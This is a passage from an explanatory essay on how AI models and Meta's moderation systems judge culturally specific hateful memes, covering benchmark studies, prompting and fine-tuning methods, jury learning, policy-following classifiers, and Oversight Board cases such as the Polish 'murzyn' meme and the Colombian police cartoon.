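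In MemeBridge, Zhu and colleagues found that Chinese and American models performed similarly at interpreting American memes. They suggest that developers' safety training has removed obvious national biases. The models may also have learned from much of the same internet text, which would make them similar without removing any bias. In Multi3Hate, the large version of Qwen2-VL, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, matched the American labels about 13 percentage points more often than the Chinese ones on the English memes. The model's leniency could explain much of that gap, but there is no sign that it reproduced the judgement of Chinese annotators in particular.

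### Taking an attack for a joke

A model can also understand a meme but judge it differently from local people. This seems to happen often with the native Arabic memes in AHA-MEMES, which Kmainasi and colleagues collected from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X. They tested models on 1,000 of the 5,000 memes their trained annotators had labelled.

About a third of the test memes were hateful. Without any examples to learn from, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 45.7% of them, GPT-5 caught 28.2%, and the newer but smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash caught only 10.4%. Overall accuracy makes the models look better than this because most of the memes were harmless. GPT-5 was right about 74% of all the memes, but a program that called everything harmless would have been right about 66%.

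Kmainasi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain its answers in Arabic, then read the explanations for memes it had misclassified. They found that it recognised the templates and interpreted the dialects correctly. It missed hateful memes because it treated sectarian, religious and misogynistic attacks as humour or satire. Its false positives were mostly crude jokes in dialect that the annotators considered offensive but not hateful.

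Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly used a different threshold for what counts as hateful, whereas the models in MemeBench often lacked the facts. These problems can overlap, since someone who doesn't know how a sectarian insult has been used before may think it is only a joke. A model's explanation is also not always a reliable account of how it reached its answer.

The instructions may have made the models more lenient. They told the models not to penalise a meme just for being crude or political, and listed "satire of ideas/events" as not hateful. But the instructions also defined hate more broadly than the annotators' definition did, by including attacks on political and social groups. Gemini 3.5 Flash would probably still have missed most of the hateful memes if the instructions had been less lenient.

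These results don't show that the models judged the memes as Americans would, because no Americans labelled them. An American who understood the sectarian insults might have found the memes as hateful as the Arabic speakers did. A model that misses most hateful Arabic memes may have a high threshold for hate everywhere, or it may be especially bad at recognising attacks on groups that English-language sources rarely discuss.

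*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* makes the stronger claim that models converge on Western safety norms when they judge native memes in six languages. Its evidence has the same gap, because the study compares the models' judgements with each collection's existing labels, and no Western annotators judged the Arabic, Bengali or Mexican memes.

Its results don't show a simple advantage for English either. On macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to each label, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.756 on the Arabic memes and 0.650 on the English ones when the prompts were in English. Scores from different collections can't be used to rank a model's knowledge of different countries. The English memes came from the Hateful Memes Challenge, whose creators designed it to be difficult, so the gap doesn't show that Gemini understands Arab culture better than American culture.

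### When AI models write the answer key

Asking several people in each country to label every meme is slow and expensive. To reduce this work, Xing, Chai and colleagues had AI models do much of the labelling for *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026). Their collection, M³, contains 2,455 memes from X, the Chinese platform Weibo and the anonymous forum 4chan.

Three small vision-language models labelled each meme as hateful or normal. If they agreed, the system accepted the label, and if not, a person reviewed it. Three graduates then voted on whether each label was right, and the team kept only the memes whose labels at least two of them approved.

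This can hide a bias that the labelling models share with the model being tested. Suppose 100 memes are hateful to people who know the local references. The labelling models recognise 60 of these, and the human checkers find another 10, so the collection contains 70 memes labelled hateful. If a new model recognises the same 60, it scores 60 out of 70, or 86%, although it has caught only 60% of the hateful memes. The other 30 are labelled harmless, so the model is marked correct when it misses them.

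The human vote offers some protection, but probably not much against this kind of error. The graduates decided whether to accept an existing label, and that label may have influenced them. Three people are also unlikely to know all the local references in posts written in languages including English, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Hebrew.

The results may be partly circular, because the model with the highest score was also one of the three that produced the labels. When the models saw only the meme, that model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, matched 90.3% of the labels, compared with 86.3% for GPT-4o and 67.0% for the much more capable Gemini 3. Its role in the labelling may not fully explain its score, because Qwen3-VL-8B, a related model that did not label anything, scored 86.8%.

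A benchmark like this can still show that a model differs sharply from the models that labelled it. Gemini 3 caught only about 17% of the hateful Weibo memes when it also saw the accompanying posts, compared with 71% of the hateful 4chan memes. Xing and colleagues interpret this as a weakness with Chinese content. The gap could also reflect how openly people express hatred on each platform, since many of the 4chan posts contain slurs. Gemini 3 did even worse on X, catching about 11%, although most of the content there was not Chinese.

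M³'s labels can't show whether Gemini 3's judgement was too American, because they don't represent any particular country. If Gemini 3 classifies a Weibo meme as harmless but the meme is labelled "hate", most Chinese people might agree with either judgement.

*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), a study of online hate in Singapore, tested eight language models as annotators. One matched a set of human-checked labels very closely, with a kappa of 0.91. But agreement between the models reached a kappa of only about 0.42, so the amount of hate found in the data depended heavily on which model labelled it. The study therefore focuses on comparisons between languages and target groups rather than on the total.

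Kmainasi and colleagues also released about 66,000 extra Arabic memes labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labelled only 0.87% of them hateful. Most of these memes are probably harmless, because the team had already picked out 5,000 others, a higher share of them hateful, for people to label. But if Gemini 3.1 Pro misses as many hateful memes as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, the true share could be about twice as high. The team recommends Gemini's labels for training and other research, and tests models only on the memes that people labelled.

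AI judgement can still affect a benchmark that people have labelled, because models may help choose the memes. The AI model Gemma 3 helped choose the 5,000 Arabic memes, and Llama 3, a language model from Meta, helped choose those in Multi3Hate. Bui and colleagues gave Llama 3 each caption with and without a written description of the picture, and looked for captions that it labelled hateful only when the description was included. A meme with an insult that Llama 3 couldn't recognise may therefore never have reached the annotators. Such memes are the most likely to reveal gaps in a model's knowledge of other countries, so Multi3Hate may overstate how much the models know.

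## Can a model be made to judge by local standards?

Researchers have tried many ways of making AI models judge memes as local people do. Most have had little effect, and those that worked seem mainly to have made the models better at judging memes in general. For example, training a model on Indian labels raised its agreement with Indian annotators by seven percentage points, but training it on Chinese labels raised that same agreement almost as much.

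No method could make a model match a country's labels perfectly, because annotators within each country also disagreed. In Multi3Hate, a second group of five Indians would probably have matched a little over 80% of the first group's labels. GPT-4o matched about 63% of those labels on the English memes, so it could improve by nearly 20 points.

### Naming the country

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which country's standard to use. Bui and colleagues did this by adding a phrase such as "in Germany" to their questions about whether a meme was hate speech. GPT-4o's agreement on the English memes then fell for all five countries, by 1.2 percentage points for the United States, 3.1 for India, 3.2 for Mexico, 3.7 for Germany and 4.2 for China. The fall was statistically significant for every country except the United States.

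Naming the country lowered agreement less when the memes were in that country's language, but it still didn't raise it. GPT-4o's agreement with German labels on German memes fell by 2.0 points, and its agreement with Indian labels on Hindi memes fell by 2.7. Neither drop was significant. Qwen2-VL's agreement with Indian labels on Hindi memes stayed the same.

GPT-4o may have become more lenient when the question named a country. If so, its agreement should have fallen least with the Americans, the least strict group, and most with the Chinese, the strictest. It did, although it fell less for India than this explanation would predict. The question's wording is also ambiguous, since "hate speech in Germany" could mean what Germans find hateful or what German law forbids.

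Zhu and colleagues told models to answer as a native of the United States or of China while interpreting American memes. They concluded that models can adapt to a cultural perspective, because each model's overall performance score rose in both roles. In the American role, however, GPT-4o chose the right explanation slightly less often (72.7%, down from 75.4%), and its score rose only because the explanations it wrote came closer to the wording of the reference explanations.

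When GPT-4o played the role of a Chinese person, it chose the right explanation 72.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% for real Chinese participants. The role-play did not reproduce the participants' more limited knowledge of American memes. The scores measured agreement with American answers, so a model that imitated the Chinese participants perfectly would have scored badly.

### Asking in the local language

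Bui and colleagues found that asking a model in the local language did not significantly improve its agreement with the matching country's labels for any country tested. When they translated the definition of hate speech and the questions, GPT-4o's agreement changed by +0.3 points for German, −0.2 for Spanish and +0.7 for Mandarin.

When Qwen2-VL was prompted in Hindi, its agreement with Indian labels on the Hindi memes rose by 5.1 points, which was not significant. Its agreement with German labels rose by 6.1 points and with Chinese labels by 6.5. The Hindi prompt seems to have made the model better at judging Hindi memes without making its judgement any more Indian.

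*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* tested prompts in six languages on existing collections of memes, and concluded that prompts in the local language significantly improve detection. Its main results only partly support this. They give each model's average macro-F1 across the six languages, with and without labelled examples in the prompt:

| Model | English prompt, no examples | Local prompt, no examples | English prompt, with examples | Local prompt, with examples |
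|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.663 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.652 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.314 | 0.386 | 0.583 | 0.593 |
| CogVLM2 (Chinese version) | 0.482 | 0.287 | 0.435 | 0.528 |

Without examples, switching to the local language lowered the average for four of the six models. Gemini barely changed, and only InstructBLIP, by far the weakest, improved much.

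Even Gemini's small gain depends on the German memes. Without them, its average also falls slightly with local prompts. The German memes are a poor test. Bui and colleagues point out that their captions are translations of English ones from the Hateful Memes Challenge, so they are not native German memes. The German scores also appear to come from very few memes. The full collection has 179, but a sample of 11 hateful and 8 harmless memes reproduces most of the scores exactly. In a sample that small, one different answer can move a score by 0.07.

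GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless Arabic memes when prompted in English and 57% when prompted in Arabic. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* suggests that prompts in the local language make the model react to individual aggressive or slang words even when the meme is harmless. The paper attributes this to safety training centred on English, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

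### Translating the meme

Some moderation systems translate content into English before a model judges it, because models usually know English best. This approach is called translate-then-detect. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* tested it by putting each caption through Google Translate and leaving the picture unchanged. The models did best with the original captions, and translating them into English lowered the scores of both strong and weak models.

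One of its examples is an Arabic meme in which someone reacts with exaggerated innocence to a partner's complaint. The complaint means something like "you've put me off dating", but Google Translate turned it into "You made me hate girls". A model that has learned to look for the word "hate" next to a protected group will flag the English sentence, although an Arabic speaker would see only a joke about relationships.

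Translation can also hide an attack, so the same system can miss hateful jokes as well as delete harmless ones. The study found that Bengali sarcasm often became a bland statement in English, and that translations of Arabic dialect lost the political references that made a meme hateful.

Native speakers rated samples of the translations for how well they preserved the meaning. Translations from Arabic into English averaged 3.75 out of 4, compared with 2.89 from Spanish. The mistake about "girls" therefore came from a language pair that Google Translate generally handles well, which shows that a translator can get nearly every caption right and still fail on the few words that decide whether a meme is hateful.

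In this test, any words printed on the picture stayed in the original language, so a model that could read them could have detected a bad translation. A system that gives the model only the translated text might do worse.

### Showing local examples

Showing a model examples of what local people consider hateful might work better than giving it instructions. For each language in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, two native speakers agreed on one typical hateful meme and one typical harmless one, and the researchers put both in the prompt. This is called one-shot prompting because the model sees one example of each label.

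All six models did better with these examples and a prompt in the local language than with a plain English prompt. InstructBLIP gained 0.28, but the others gained only 0.02 to 0.05. These are the most consistent gains in the study.

The examples also changed the kind of mistakes the models made. When GPT-4o mini judged the Arabic memes with Arabic prompts, adding examples cut its false positives from 57% of harmless memes to 10%, but raised its false negatives from 7% of hateful memes to 36%. About 13% of the Arabic collection is hateful, so in 1,000 such memes, the model would wrongly flag about 87 harmless ones instead of 496, but miss about 47 hateful ones instead of 9. Most platforms would probably accept that tradeoff, but the people targeted by the additional 38 hateful memes might not.

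It is unclear whether the examples helped because they were local. Any labelled example shows a model what the task is and how to answer, which may be why InstructBLIP, the weakest model, gained so much. A fairer test would also give the models examples from a different country. If an Italian example helped with Arabic memes as much as an Arabic one did, the models would have learned nothing about Arab standards.

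### Training on local labels

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model itself, so it could in principle teach local standards more thoroughly than a prompt can. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of a small model, Qwen2-VL 7B, each on one country's labels. They split the 300 memes into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and rotated the parts so that each meme was used for testing once.

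Because they compared each version with all five countries' labels, it is possible to see how much of the improvement was local:

| Training labels | Match with US labels | German | Mexican | Indian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 67.2% | 68.2% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| United States | 71.5% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| Germany | 70.1% | 74.1% | 71.9% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Mexico | 69.2% | 73.2% | 72.3% | 68.1% | 70.4% |
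| India | 69.5% | 72.1% | 71.0% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| China | 70.1% | 72.3% | 70.2% | 68.8% | 71.9% |

Training on Indian labels raised agreement with the Indian group from 62.3% to 69.4%, the largest improvement for any country. But training on Chinese labels raised it almost as much, to 68.8%. Across the five countries, training on a country's own labels beat training on the next best set by only 0.1 to 1.4 points, and a single meme accounts for about a third of a point.

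On average, a model's agreement with a country's labels rose by about 5.8 points when it trained on those labels and by about 4.0 points when it trained on another country's. So roughly two-thirds of the gain was not specific to a culture. The models probably learned things that apply everywhere, such as how this kind of joke works and how to use the two labels.

The remaining third may still be real, because the version trained on local labels did best for all five countries. If it made no difference whose labels a model had learned from, this would happen by chance only about once in 120 times.

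Some of that local part may reflect how strict each group is rather than other cultural differences. The model trained on American labels agreed least with the Chinese labels, followed by those trained on Mexican, German, Indian and Chinese labels. This is also the order of the five groups from least to most strict. A model could produce this pattern just by learning how often to answer "hate".

The memes also share 45 templates, so a model had probably seen most of the test pictures during training, with other captions. It may have learned that captions on certain templates tend to be hateful, which would not help with a new template.

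These models had only 200 memes to learn from in each round, so they could hardly have learned much about a culture. Larger local collections now exist, such as Kmainasi and colleagues' 5,000 Arabic memes, which are labelled for whether they are hateful and for the type of hate. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* included specialised detectors, each trained on a larger collection in one language. They did well in that language and sometimes in a related one (from Spanish to Italian, for example), but very badly in distant ones. A platform that relied on such detectors would need one for each language or family of languages.

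Fine-tuning can also make a good model worse. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 435 of their American memes, and its accuracy at labelling emotions such as sarcasm fell from 87.1% to 61.1%, probably because it had learned the quirks of a small set of examples. Weaker models improved at the same task.

### Explaining the reference

If a model misses an insult because it lacks information about the event or stereotype behind it, the obvious remedy is to supply that background. *MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, Hindi and English. People familiar with the memes wrote three explanations of each and a separate note of a few sentences on its cultural background. Models then explained each meme twice, once without the note and once with it.

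The notes helped every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the explanations of nine other models from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.57 to 3.43 with the notes. Human raters' scores for a sample of the same models' explanations rose similarly, from about 2.75 to 3.54. The weaker models tended to gain most, especially on Bengali memes, where GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, went from 1.98 to 3.64.

However, some of the notes contained most of the answer. One says that a meme is about two named Bangladeshi cricketers making similar mistakes. The model has to explain that both players made the same mistake, breaking the stumps before catching the ball. A model can produce most of that explanation by rephrasing the note, even if it doesn't understand the joke.

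Even so, the notes often failed. Dipto and colleagues sorted Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong or incomplete explanations by cause and checked which ones the notes corrected. The notes fixed 13% of the errors caused by missing cultural knowledge for the English memes, 21% for the Hindi ones and 33% for the Bengali ones. Some of these percentages are based on very few errors, but they suggest that a model can be given the relevant fact and still fail to work out how the joke uses it.

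Explaining a meme better is also different from judging it by local standards. Dipto and colleagues left out hateful and political memes, and nobody in the study judged whether a meme was acceptable. A model given a note about the Logain massacre could correctly link a picture of a cauliflower to a mass grave, but it would still have to determine whether the post threatens Muslims, mocks the dead or condemns the killers.

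A model can understand a meme without recognising that it is hateful, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro understood hateful Arabic memes but took them for humour. A background note would probably have changed few of those verdicts, because the model already had the background.

Better understanding could move a model's judgments away from local opinion. GPT-4o was better than the Chinese participants in MemeBridge at explaining American memes. To predict which American memes Chinese readers would find hateful, a model would also have to predict which insults they would miss. A moderator might prefer a better-informed judgment, but it would not represent how Chinese readers judge the memes.

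### Asking many small questions

A model asked whether a meme is hateful has to make several judgements together, about who the target is, whether the meme is ironic and whether its author agrees with the insult. Bueno, Hirlimann and Kasneci (2026) separated these judgements in *MemeScouts@LT-EDI 2026*, for a research competition on homophobic and transphobic memes in English, Chinese and Hindi.

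With help from ChatGPT, the team wrote 59 questions and later added 30 more. These include whether the meme insults transgender people and whether the punchline turns the insult back on the speaker. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, gave a short answer to each question, and the team converted the answers into numbers. They then used labelled memes to train a random forest, a standard program that combines many simple decision trees, to classify memes as homophobic, transphobic or neither based on those answers.

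When Qwen3-VL chose one of the three labels directly, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.77 on the English memes, 0.32 on the Chinese and 0.21 on the Hindi. The best version of the question method scored 0.85, 0.72 and 0.67. Asking the model to reason before choosing a label made its direct answers worse in all three languages.

The comparison favours the question method, because its random forest was trained on 560 to 956 labelled memes in each language, while the direct model was given none. Some, perhaps most, of the gain may come from those labels. A fair test would fine-tune Qwen3-VL on the same memes or at least show it some examples.

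Training on labels could also make this method local. The questions are the same for every language, but each language has its own random forest, which can give the same answer a different weight. An appeal to family honour, for instance, might be a stronger sign of homophobia in Hindi memes than in English ones. Bueno and colleagues acknowledge that the questions reflect a mainly Western idea of hate against LGBTQ+ people. If no question covers a local insult, the random forest can't learn that it matters.

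The results don't show how much of the learning was cultural. For the English and Hindi memes, the most useful question was whether the meme was about sexual orientation rather than gender identity. That question helps to tell homophobia from transphobia, but it is little help in deciding whether a meme is hateful at all. An advantage of the method is that a moderator can read the individual answers and find out, for example, that the model treated a parody as serious.

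### Predicting a jury

All these methods try to predict one correct label per meme, usually the one most annotators chose, so the model gets no information about who disagreed. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed keeping every annotator's answers and choosing later whose answers should count.

Their system learns how each annotator tends to rate comments and predicts how that person would rate a new one, a little like a film recommendation service that uses your earlier ratings to predict what you will think of a film. The person running the system then chooses the makeup of the jury, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly fills the seats with annotators who fit that description, averages their predicted ratings each time, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

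The choice of jury can decide the outcome. Suppose the system predicts that 70% of Indian annotators and 40% of American annotators would call a meme hateful. A twelve-seat jury with eight Indians and four Americans would produce an average of

8 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.4 = 7.2

votes for "hateful", which is a majority. With three Indians and nine Americans, the average would be 5.7 votes, which is not.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries to judge toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, as the juries implied by the original dataset. Using the moderators' juries changed the verdict on 14% of the comments. Gordon and colleagues' system predicted individual jurors' ratings better than a standard model did, with an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05.

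This method suits local standards well because the same system could use an Indian jury in India and a German one in Germany. It would also show the moderator how each juror was likely to vote, so the moderator could tell a narrow majority from a consensus.

The method is from 2022, however, and its test used written comments rather than memes. It also needs many answers from each annotator. In Multi3Hate, each person judged only about 17 memes, which is very little evidence of their general taste, and even less of their view on a subject that came up once or twice. A jury can include only the kinds of people who labelled the original data, so a platform whose Indian annotators all spoke Hindi could not include Tamil speakers.

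### Following a written policy

Another approach is to write down the local standard and have a model apply it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic design, in which the prompt contains an instruction, a policy and a piece of content, and the model estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. The platform acts if the probability is above a threshold.

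A model can be adapted to a country by changing its threshold for calling a meme hateful or the written policy it applies. Changing the threshold is easy, but it only makes the model stricter or more lenient, and differences in strictness explained only a small part of the disagreement between Indians and Americans. Changing the policy can go further. A German version could explain that jokes about New Year in Cologne may accuse refugees of sexual assault, which would give the model far more information than adding "in Germany" to a question.

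Several recent models are designed to judge by local standards. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two that read a developer's policy each time they classify something, so the developer can change the rules without retraining the model. But they classify only text, according to the larger model's download page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. A person or another model would first have to describe a meme's picture in words, and could easily leave out the detail that matters. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on large datasets still do better on complex tasks, as Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reported.

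*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gave models that can see pictures a more realistic test. The models received the written policy of the social network Bluesky and 4,000 posts with text and images. The researchers labelled the posts themselves. Of 1,000 randomly chosen posts, only 27 broke the rules. Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of these and wrongly flagged about 15 others, while Bluesky's own system caught about three and flagged nothing wrongly. Gemini's F1 score, which balances missed posts against wrongly flagged ones, was 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system.

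When the policy gave the models only short definitions of each kind of violation, they flagged far too many posts. Specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. If the same holds for local standards, a platform would need to write much more than a sentence about each country.

Models made for safety work did worse than general ones. Llama Guard 4, a Meta model trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a newer model trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13. So a model that can accept a local policy won't necessarily apply it well.

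Even good models can apply the same policy differently. Gemma 4, for example, labelled some posts rude that Qwen3.5 labelled acceptable, and the two models cited different parts of the policy. When two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements to decide which model had made the better decision, they often disagreed too (kappa = 0.27). A written policy makes a local standard more explicit, but someone still has to interpret words such as "rude".

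Bluesky's policy is also one platform's rulebook, not a national standard. A direct test for memes would be to write guidance for each of the five Multi3Hate countries and see whether each country's guidance moved a model's answers towards that country's labels and away from the others'. If the test checked only that country's labels, any gain could be another general improvement like the one from fine-tuning.

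Past decisions could partly replace written rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that adapts to a new policy when its operators update a library of earlier cases, with no change to the models or the prompt. It is meant for policies that change over time, but a platform could also keep a separate library for each country. A decision about a cauliflower post in India could then guide later decisions about similar posts there.

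Majumdar and colleagues found that giving the best models earlier decisions worked about as well as giving them written rules (0.59 against 0.60 for Gemini 3.5), but cost nearly three times as much. Typical examples of each violation worked best, while using the removed posts most similar to the new one made models flag too much. With an Indian case library, a harmless cauliflower recipe might bring up removed posts that used cauliflower as a threat.

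## How do global platforms catch memes that only locals understand?

Meta tries to catch such memes with lists of local slurs, staff who know the region and reports from users, and it is now handing much of the reviewing to AI models. All of these can fail. Whoever decides may not know the reference, or may know it but think the rules forbid taking it into account, as probably happened with the Knin cartoon. Meta's software can then apply a wrong decision to every copy of the picture.

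### One rule and many lists of slurs

Meta's rule on hateful conduct is the same everywhere, but the company keeps separate lists of slurs for different markets, such as Poland. It can therefore forbid a word in one market and allow it in another.

Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), updated in June 2025, describes how a word gets onto one of the company's slur lists. Regional teams analyse how people use the word on the platform and note any other local meanings. They weigh the harm it does against the risk of deleting legitimate posts. Regional staff review every list once a year, with extra reviews around elections and crises, and propose words to add or remove. Policy staff then check the proposals and consult outside experts, including organisations that Meta calls Trusted Partners. A listed slur can stay up if someone uses it about themselves, reports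 it as news or condemns it.

Other platforms also work with outside organisations. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, describes itself as a trusted partner of TikTok and YouTube as well as Meta.

Word lists help with captions that contain a slur, but not with the cauliflower meme or "New Year in Cologne", because neither contains a word that Meta could sensibly ban. To catch those memes, a platform needs someone who recognises the reference and gets to see the post.

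The number of local reviewers is hard to find. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. Meta also publishes information about the language skills of the staff who moderate for Türkiye. But the EU requirement doesn't cover Hindi, Urdu or Sinhala, so figures are missing for some of the places where critics have complained most about a lack of local reviewers.

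### A Polish word that was not on the list

Before the June 2024 European Parliament elections, the Polish far-right alliance Confederation posted a meme on its official Facebook page. It shows the prime minister, Donald Tusk, looking through the peephole of a door as a Black man walks up behind him. In the text, a visitor says he has brought "the murzyn from the immigration pact", a reference to a new EU agreement on migration. The post received about 170,000 views, and ten users reported it for hate speech.

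"Murzyn" is a Polish word for a Black person. In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), the majority considered it a slur and overturned Meta's decision to leave the meme up. In 2020, the Polish Language Council had called the word archaic and pejorative and advised against using it in public. The main Polish dictionaries now describe it as offensive. Experts told the Board that the word once also meant "slave" and appears in proverbs implying that Black people are inferior or unclean.

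Meta already knew about the word, having considered adding it to the Polish list in 2023. It decided against this because the word had historically been neutral and resembled other words, which the company feared it would delete by mistake. Some Polish speakers still consider the word neutral, so asking a local reviewer might not have changed the result. A minority of Board members agreed with Meta that the word did not meet its definition of a slur, and wanted clearer evidence that using it inherently creates an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation.

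The list mattered a great deal here because the majority thought Meta's rules would have allowed the meme without that one word. A party can campaign against immigration on Facebook, and the picture of a Black man behind the prime minister would not have been enough reason to remove the post.

The case also shows a weakness in relying on users to point out local insults. Ten people reported the word, but according to the Board, Meta did not prioritise their reports or appeals for review, and did not tell them so. User reports help only if somebody reads them, which matters more now that Meta relies on them more heavily.

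The Board recommended that Meta add the word to its Polish list and consult affected groups when it reviews such lists. A year after the election, Meta agreed to involve outside groups earlier in its annual review, but it promised only to start its usual assessment of the word.

### "Gang rape specialists"

The Board decided a German case at the same time. A Facebook page had posted an apparently AI-generated picture of a blonde, blue-eyed woman holding up her hand in a stop gesture. The text said people should no longer come to Germany because the country did not need any more "gang rape specialists".

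This meme takes little local knowledge to understand. A German reader may think of the Cologne assaults, but an American who has never heard of them can still understand its claim about immigrants. Meta left the post up because its ban on calling a group sexual predators applies only when a post is about more than half of the group, and reviewers must leave the post up when they can't tell. Meta considered it "unclear" whether the post referred to all immigrants, most of them or some.

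This presumption has a large effect on memes in particular, because a picture can use one man to represent a whole group but can't express "most", and captions are short. If Meta acts only when the author spells out that a meme is about the majority of a group, many memes that generalise about that group will stay up.

The Board's majority wanted Meta to reverse the presumption, so that "immigrants are gang rapists" would break the rule and "some immigrants are gang rapists" would not. A minority objected that users should not have to qualify their opinions so carefully, and noted that the post cited an article on the German parliament's website about suspects in such crimes. Meta refused, for much the same reason as the minority. It wants to protect statements about "some" or "lots of" a group, even offensive ones.

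The present rule misses general attacks that leave out the word "all", while the Board's version would remove some clumsy remarks about particular criminals. Knowing more about Germany would not settle which of these errors is worse.

The Board also found that users in many countries could not read the current rules. Meta updated its hate speech policy in December 2023 and enforced the new version worldwide for many months, but published it only in American English. Everyone else saw an outdated translation by default.

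### A joke about Turkey, posted in English

Sending posts to reviewers by language or country doesn't always work. In an earlier case, from December 2020, a user in the United States posted an English-language meme about Turkey and Armenia, and a user in Sri Lanka reported it. Reviewers who specialise in English or in the United States would have no particular reason to know about Turkish politics.

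The meme uses the "two buttons" template, a cartoon of a sweating man who can't decide which of two red buttons to press. The user replaced the man's face with a Turkish flag. One button says that the Armenian genocide is a lie, and the other says that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it.

Read separately, the two statements are hateful or nearly so. Someone who knows the template will expect the two options to contradict each other, and these do, because a massacre that never happened can't also have been deserved. The flag refers to the Turkish government, which denies that the killings of Armenians from 1915 onwards were genocide. The joke is therefore about the government's excuses and is sympathetic to the Armenians.

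According to the Oversight Board's *“Two buttons” meme*, two moderators reviewed the post. One decided it was hate speech, and the other decided it broke the rule against cruel and insensitive content. Facebook (now Meta) removed it under the second rule. When the user appealed, Facebook decided the post was hate speech but did not tell the user that its reason for removing the post had changed. It later told the Board that the cruelty rule did not apply because the meme did not name or depict a real victim.

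Both moderators wanted to remove the meme, and neither treated it as satire. Facebook argued that the sweating figure might be condemning the statements or embracing them. The majority of the Board disagreed, citing the flag, a "thinking face" emoji that the user had added, and the way people normally use the template. A minority still found the user's intention unclear. The Board was divided even with 23 public comments and outside advisers on the region's politics and languages, which is much more help than a moderator with a long queue has.

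Facebook did not object to the first button because its global rule banned denial of the Holocaust but not of other genocides. It justified the difference by citing the rise in antisemitism and widespread ignorance about the Holocaust. Armenian readers might well have found the first statement as bad as the second.

The Board recommended giving moderators access to Facebook's local operations teams and enough time to consult them. It also wanted users to be able to say in an appeal that their post was satire or condemned hatred. Facebook had an exception for satire but had left it out of its published rules. Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content* reported that the company agreed to publish the exception. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes a later change that lets people explain their posts when they appeal.

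That is an easy way to get local knowledge, since the person who made a meme usually knows what it refers to. But someone who posts a threat can also call it satire. It also helps only after Meta has removed something. When a hateful meme stays up because no moderator understood it, the person best placed to explain it is the one who reported it.

### One decision for every copy

Meta uses software to find copies of a meme, so moderators do not look at every one. Once they have decided that a picture breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a Media Matching Service bank. The software converts the picture into a string of data called a hash and compares it with the hashes of other pictures. Some banks check pictures as users upload them, and others also search old posts. Depending on the bank, the software may delete a match, put a warning screen over it, or leave it alone because reviewers have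 already found the picture harmless.

Hash matching can spread local knowledge efficiently. If one Croatian reviewer recognises the insult in a picture from Knin, the software can remove copies in places where no reviewer would have understood it. But it spreads mistakes just as efficiently. And because a hash describes only the picture, a match doesn't show whether the person posting it supports the message, condemns it or is writing a news story about it.

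The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes what can go wrong. In September 2020, during widespread protests after a police killing, a user in Colombia posted a parody of the national police crest. In the cartoon, three officers with batons beat and kick someone who is lying on the ground, next to a book and a pencil. The words on the crest, "Bolillo y Pata", mean "baton and kick". (The force's real motto is "Dios y Patria", or "God and Fatherland".)

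A reviewer mistakenly added this cartoon to an image bank for criminal organisations. It isn't known why, but someone who did not recognise the police crest could have taken it for a gang's emblem. The software found and deleted the post in January 2022, sixteen months after the user had shared it. Only three people had viewed it, and nobody had reported it.

The software also deleted other copies of the cartoon, and 215 of the affected users appealed. Meta's reviewers decided in favour of 210 of them, or 98%. The user whose case reached the Board was presumably one of the other five, since Meta had rejected that appeal and said the cartoon broke its rule on violence and incitement. Meta told the Board how many copies were deleted in total but did not let it publish the figure.

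Each of the 210 successful appeals restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank. Meta's system for flagging banked pictures with many successful appeals alerted its engineers, but a month later, when the Board asked about the case, the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta then admitted that the cartoon broke no rule and restored the remaining copies.

Meta did have a safeguard against this kind of mistake, because two reviewers must agree before a picture enters a bank of this type. If each of them wrongly condemns a harmless picture 5% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only

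0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

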